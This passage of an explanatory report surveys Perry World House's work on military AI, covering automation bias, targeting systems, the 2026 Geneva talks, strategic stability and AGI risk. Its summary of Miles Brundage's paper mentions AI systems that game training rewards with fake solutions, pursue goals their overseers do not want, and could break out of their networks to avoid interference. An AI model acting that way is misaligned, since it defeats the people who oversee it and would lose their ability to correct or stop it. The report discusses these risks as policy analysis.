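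Military training may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish that. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. A short exercise on a screen does not reproduce the stress of combat, and the cadets had not yet served as officers. The experiment also left out errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

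Accidents have involved both too much reliance on automated systems and too little. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and crews' habit of relying on the automatic settings made matters worse. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

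Human judgment is therefore a useful but unreliable safeguard, even when a trained person can see the evidence. This supports the campaigners' doubts about the American standard. It is also a problem for them, because a treaty requiring a person to approve every target would rely on the same judgment. How much time and training that person has may matter as much as whether the rules require their approval.

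### Maven and the limits of a weapons policy

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so it does not govern decision-support systems such as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help identify targets. Before 2026, one Army corps used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US forces reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days, which helped them attack thousands of targets in a short time.

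That speed leaves commanders less time to question each recommendation. Horowitz told Schneider that he worried about this more than about rogue drone swarms. He said the danger was that senior leaders who know little about AI would trust it too much, because the training and procedures that restrain troops in the field may not apply to them.

Campaigners share some of this concern. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, included "AI in the targeting cycle" in her criticism of the 2026 talks. But the CCW talks concern lethal autonomous weapon systems, so a treaty from them might not cover Maven either. The Political Declaration does cover systems like Maven, but it is voluntary.

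### The 2026 review conference

In 2023 the parties to the CCW asked a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons, leaving open whether it would be binding. Forty-two states said in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 said so a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and by midweek Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. Such an instrument could prohibit some weapons and only regulate others, so not all 98 necessarily support a total ban.

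The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. The United States wanted to spend five years on non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026). The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate one within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*.

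Løvold (2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, though as a supporter of binding rules. Supporters of a treaty made repeated concessions on the final night. The proposed "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the draft.

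States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, without settling whether it would be binding. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that the work should establish which weapons states can forbid under the laws of war and which they can regulate. That would at least address Horowitz's question about definitions. Human Rights Watch's Verity Coyle called the outcome "disappointing". Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, called it an "empty agreement" and urged states to take the issue to another forum.

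Negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons in another forum could avoid the veto, but the states whose weapons matter most might not join. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines outside the CCW, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. The absence of such states is also the main weakness of the Political Declaration.

### Did voluntary rules displace a treaty?

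The suspicion that they did has some basis. In 2023 the Arms Control Association traced the American framework to the CCW talks, where many states wanted a binding ban and the United States was resisting negotiations. The United States thus offered voluntary principles while opposing a binding ban, and in 2026 it again preferred guidelines to a treaty.

But the treaty had stalled long before the declaration existed. States had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for about nine years by then, and support for binding rules kept growing afterwards. Russia, whose objections led to the removal of the word "negotiate", had never endorsed the declaration. There is also little reason to think the United States would have accepted a treaty if Horowitz and his colleagues had proposed nothing.

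The declaration therefore mostly filled a gap that vetoes had left. It may still have eased pressure on Washington, which could cite it as a constructive step. The best test would be whether states that endorsed the declaration then became less willing to back a treaty, and there is no sign of that in the rising totals.

### Defence funding and outside roles

Horowitz has close ties to the Pentagon, whose policies he defends. He held several posts there, and Air Force and Minerva funding supported some of his work with Kahn. He has also had an advisory role at WestExec Advisors, a Washington consultancy founded by former national security officials. Without knowing which clients he advised, if any, outsiders cannot tell whether that work involved autonomous weapons.

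The ties extend to the research on human judgment. The June 2023 version of *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* lists only the University of Pennsylvania as Horowitz's affiliation, although he was a Pentagon official at the time. It has no funding statement, so it does not show whether the Air Force or Minerva money paid for the experiment. It also does not mention Perry World House, although *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, Horowitz and Kahn's 2021 survey of 690 American local officials, does. Laura Resnick Samotin, who co-wrote the cadet study, works at West Point, whose training the study presents favourably.

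None of this shows that the results are biased. Horowitz and Kahn registered the plan for their nine-country experiment in advance, and Horowitz said that the data and question wording from his 2016 survey were public. Kahn and colleagues also reported that, contrary to their prediction, the cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. Other researchers can check findings like these more easily than they can check Horowitz's confidence that the Pentagon will follow its own rules, which rests partly on his experience of helping to write them.

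## Why does it treat military AI as a problem of competition and stability?

Perry World House's work on military AI largely follows Horowitz's view that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a particular weapon. Many states will have access to it, so he asks which of them will use it best and whether their rivalry will make war more likely.

Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of civilisation, mainly fear instead that people will lose control of very capable systems. They also fear that competition will bring this about sooner. Since 2025 the centre has published work on that danger too, although Horowitz still mostly leaves it aside in his own research.

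### Adoption and military power

Horowitz's interest in competition goes back to his 2010 book on how military innovations spread. Its argument implies that a country can invent a technology and still lose the advantage to a rival that uses it better. Horowitz (2026) similarly wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that leadership in technology is "less than half the battle" for military power.

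One of his examples is the American Civil War. Breech-loading and repeating rifles already worked well when the war began, but leading Union generals preferred the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew, which probably made the army less effective. An army today could likewise gain little from an excellent targeting system if its officers did not trust it.

This theory gives governments a reason to adopt AI quickly, which can be dangerous. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre argued that military competition over AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race. But he warned that states may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems if they believe they are in a race.

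### "When Speed Kills"

Horowitz set out the stability problem in "When Speed Kills", which he published in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* and presented at Oxford in 2019. According to GovAI's summary, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he asked how autonomous weapons could affect arms races, crises and escalation, given that they may act faster and leave humans with less control over battlefield choices.

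Rivals feel pressure to race because each fears being slower. If one side's weapons need human approval and the other's do not, the first side may lose, so each has a reason to automate first. Neither can easily check what the other has done, because how autonomous a weapon is depends on software that outsiders cannot see.

Speed also makes waiting in a crisis more dangerous. In remarks summarised in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed can mean losing a war sooner as well as winning it sooner. A government that expects to lose within hours has more reason to strike first. It may also adopt riskier nuclear procedures. Horowitz's examples are launching missiles on warning of an attack, before any warhead has landed, and authorising commanders in advance to launch them.

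Once fighting starts, automated systems can respond to each other before officers understand what is happening. Officers under time pressure are also more likely to accept a machine's advice without checking it. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly concluded that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz worries that a future officer in his position might trust the machine, or that there might be no officer on duty.

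These arguments do not necessarily favour voluntary measures. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) also expected arms races and escalation, but they concluded that autonomous weapons needed arms control. Horowitz's preference for confidence-building measures also depends on his judgement of what rival states will accept.

### An invented crisis

Suppose two nuclear-armed states, Arda and Belmar, patrol a disputed strait with armed drone boats. A Belmar boat misclassifies a sudden turn by an Arda boat as an attack and sinks it. Other Arda boats, programmed to defend one another, return fire within seconds. By the time the two defence ministries hear about it, the exchange has destroyed eleven boats.

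Arda's leaders cannot tell whether Belmar ordered the first shot, but they know its missiles could destroy their command centres within minutes. One general wants to bomb the missile bases immediately. Another wants to let submarine commanders launch nuclear weapons if they lose contact with the capital. Belmar's satellites detect the preparations, and its leaders now have the same reasons to act first. Neither government wanted a war, and people are still making the biggest decisions, but they have little time and poor information.

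The autonomous incidents agreement that Horowitz has long proposed could have helped at two points. Before the crisis, the two navies could have told each other where they were using autonomous boats and agreed how far apart to keep them. After the first sinking, Belmar could have reported a malfunction through an agreed channel and recalled its boats, giving Arda a reason to wait. The agreement could not have stopped the exchange of fire, which was over in seconds.

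Arda would also have to believe the message. Horowitz accepts that it is hard to show that a software accident was really an accident, and he expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. He says the original Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly". A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would rule out an automatic launch, but not the second general's plan, because the submarine commanders are human.

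### How likely is this?

Horowitz does not think AI must make nuclear war more likely, and he says there is too little evidence to settle the question. Militaries want their weapons to work, and leaders usually want to keep control over escalation. Better detection could give leaders more time to decide. Finding and destroying an enemy's mobile missile launchers would remain difficult, because they can move after a sensor spots them and before a weapon arrives.

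He expects a state's choices to depend mainly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as its second-strike capability. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to risk using unreliable automation. North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted. Autocrats who distrust their own officers might also want machines that cannot disobey.

Horowitz also describes how trust in a new technology changes. People first trust it too much, then too little, and eventually about as much as it deserves. The first period is the most dangerous, so he recommends training users to understand what a system can and cannot do. The sequence is plausible, but it is a conceptual model that he has not tested on nuclear forces. It also assumes that militaries will survive their mistakes and have time to learn from them.

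### Should states govern AI like nuclear weapons?

In June 2025 Horowitz and Kahn argued against using nuclear non-proliferation as a model for governing AI, in an AI Frontiers article titled *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They were responding to technology leaders such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear facilities. The article was not a Perry World House publication. CSET's listing gives Kahn's affiliation as CSET and Horowitz's as the Council on Foreign Relations.

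They gave three reasons why the comparison between AI and nuclear technology fails. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important political use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Nuclear programmes need plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can restrict, but AI has no equivalent ingredient. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.

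Advanced computer chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, because a few companies dominate their design and manufacture. Horowitz and Kahn replied that smugglers already get chips into China, that Chinese firms may catch up, and that better algorithms can reduce the need for chips. Anyone can also copy a finished model. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

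This is a strong argument against trying to stop AI in general from spreading, but a less convincing one against controls on a handful of the most advanced projects, which still need enormous numbers of chips. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, might give its creator a lasting advantage and so undermine their third reason, though they call the concept "ambiguous and unproven". For people who expect superintelligence soon, that exception matters more than the rest of the argument.

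### The case that loss of control matters more

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the starkest version of that case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. If they are right, it hardly matters which country builds it first.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a case that relies less on that extreme outcome. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that Perry World House commissioned with the research organisation RAND. Developers now train AI partly by trial and error, rewarding it for solving problems, which can teach a system to produce something that only looks like a solution. A system may understand what people want without being motivated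 to do it. It might even break out of its computer network so that nobody could interfere with its goal.

Brundage thinks competition makes this worse because careful work takes time. He noted that companies once held some models back for many months, but outside testing now often lasts days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy allowing it to relax safeguards if competitors did. He acknowledged that safety testing had also become more efficient, but pointed out that companies still released models with faults they could easily have found.

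Brundage's military fears overlap with Horowitz's. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene, and a pre-emptive war to stop a rival from gaining AI that would give it a decisive advantage. But the two differ on what better technology would do. Horowitz suggests that faster progress could reduce some nuclear risks, because more reliable algorithms would cause fewer accidents. That makes sense if the danger is a system that fails at its task, but faster progress could make things worse if the danger is a capable system with the wrong goals.

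Brundage and Horowitz also differ over how soon the problem will arrive. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Horowitz's 2026 article focuses on algorithms for specific tasks and excludes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a human expert can. To show how uncertain forecasts are, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected algorithms to do mathematical research in about 45 years. AI was proving new theorems within nine years of that survey, which weakens the case for leaving general systems out of the analysis, though it doesn't show that people will lose control of them.

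The remaining disagreement is about whether familiar diplomatic tools are enough. Brundage supports confidence-building measures and cites Horowitz and Scharre's work on them, but he also wants common safety standards and inspections modelled partly on the IAEA. Unlike Horowitz and Kahn, he thinks chips are concentrated enough to make inspections possible. He admits that inspectors who know where chips are still can't tell what they are used for, and that the methods needed to find out do not yet exist.

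### How far has the centre moved?

The RAND collection, which Horowitz co-edited, appeared in September 2025 and contains sharply different views. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge one another's progress. A faster race could therefore be safer if rivals could see roughly how far each other had progressed. But racing gives them a reason to hide their progress, a doubt the editors also raise in their introduction.

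The other papers are mostly about relations between states. James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely disarm a nuclear rival, partly because nobody could test such an attack realistically. He worries more about individuals and small groups gaining weapons of mass destruction. Karl Mueller points out that a leader might attack because of a mistaken belief about a rival's AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for instance using special hardware or verifiable watermarks.

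The centre then held a conference on 6 and 7 October 2025. Henry and Shattuck report in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Governance and International Politics* that participants called the "AGI race" ill-defined and prioritised spreading existing AI through the economy and government. Participants expected AGI to emerge gradually and nuclear deterrence to survive it. Their near-term military concerns were speed and opaque systems, much as in "When Speed Kills". They also thought an overloaded human could become a "rubber stamp" for a machine's decisions.

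The recommendations presented catastrophic risk as a shared interest on which rivals might start to cooperate. Conference participants who answered a small survey split evenly on whether international talks on the safety of non-military AI should be combined with talks on military AI. The centre has widened its subject considerably, but the conference's conclusions changed less because participants preferred to fit AGI into existing strategic theories. Henry and Shattuck credit the centre's research with giving rise to the Political Declaration, but that is the centre's own account.

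Christian Ruhl, a former member of staff, had already connected the two agendas. He published at Perry World House before joining Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. His 2022 Founders Pledge report on autonomous weapons and military AI focused on strategic stability and global catastrophic risks. Ruhl warned, for example, that a fast automated cyber clash could accidentally spread into nuclear command systems and look like preparation for a first strike. Like Horowitz, he doubted that a ban was the right approach.

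Ruhl therefore brought the stability agenda into philanthropy on catastrophic risk. RAND lists Founders Pledge among the organisations that made or recommended gifts to its AGI initiative, but there is no evidence that Ruhl arranged such a gift or that the money funded the papers with Penn.

### The Trump-Xi understanding

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 gave some indication of what rivals will agree to. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

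The agreement is notable because both governments had refused to endorse the REAIM summit's statement in February. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the same day as the agreement. Rivals may make a narrow promise to each other even when one of them opposes general rules.

But Bessent did not define a "major" action or say what a human would have to do to be "involved", so an officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour might count. One of his statements also covers any military decision, while the other covers only major ones. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)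 mentions a plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", but Xi used the phrase for the whole relationship, including trade.

An agreement from September may prove more useful. The two governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In the invented crisis, Arda and Belmar could disagree about whether sinking a drone boat was a major military action, but a working channel would at least let Belmar report the malfunction.

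Both steps resemble measures Horowitz has recommended, but no evidence links either step to him or to Perry World House. A more obvious precedent is the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control nuclear weapons, reached three months after Horowitz left the Pentagon.
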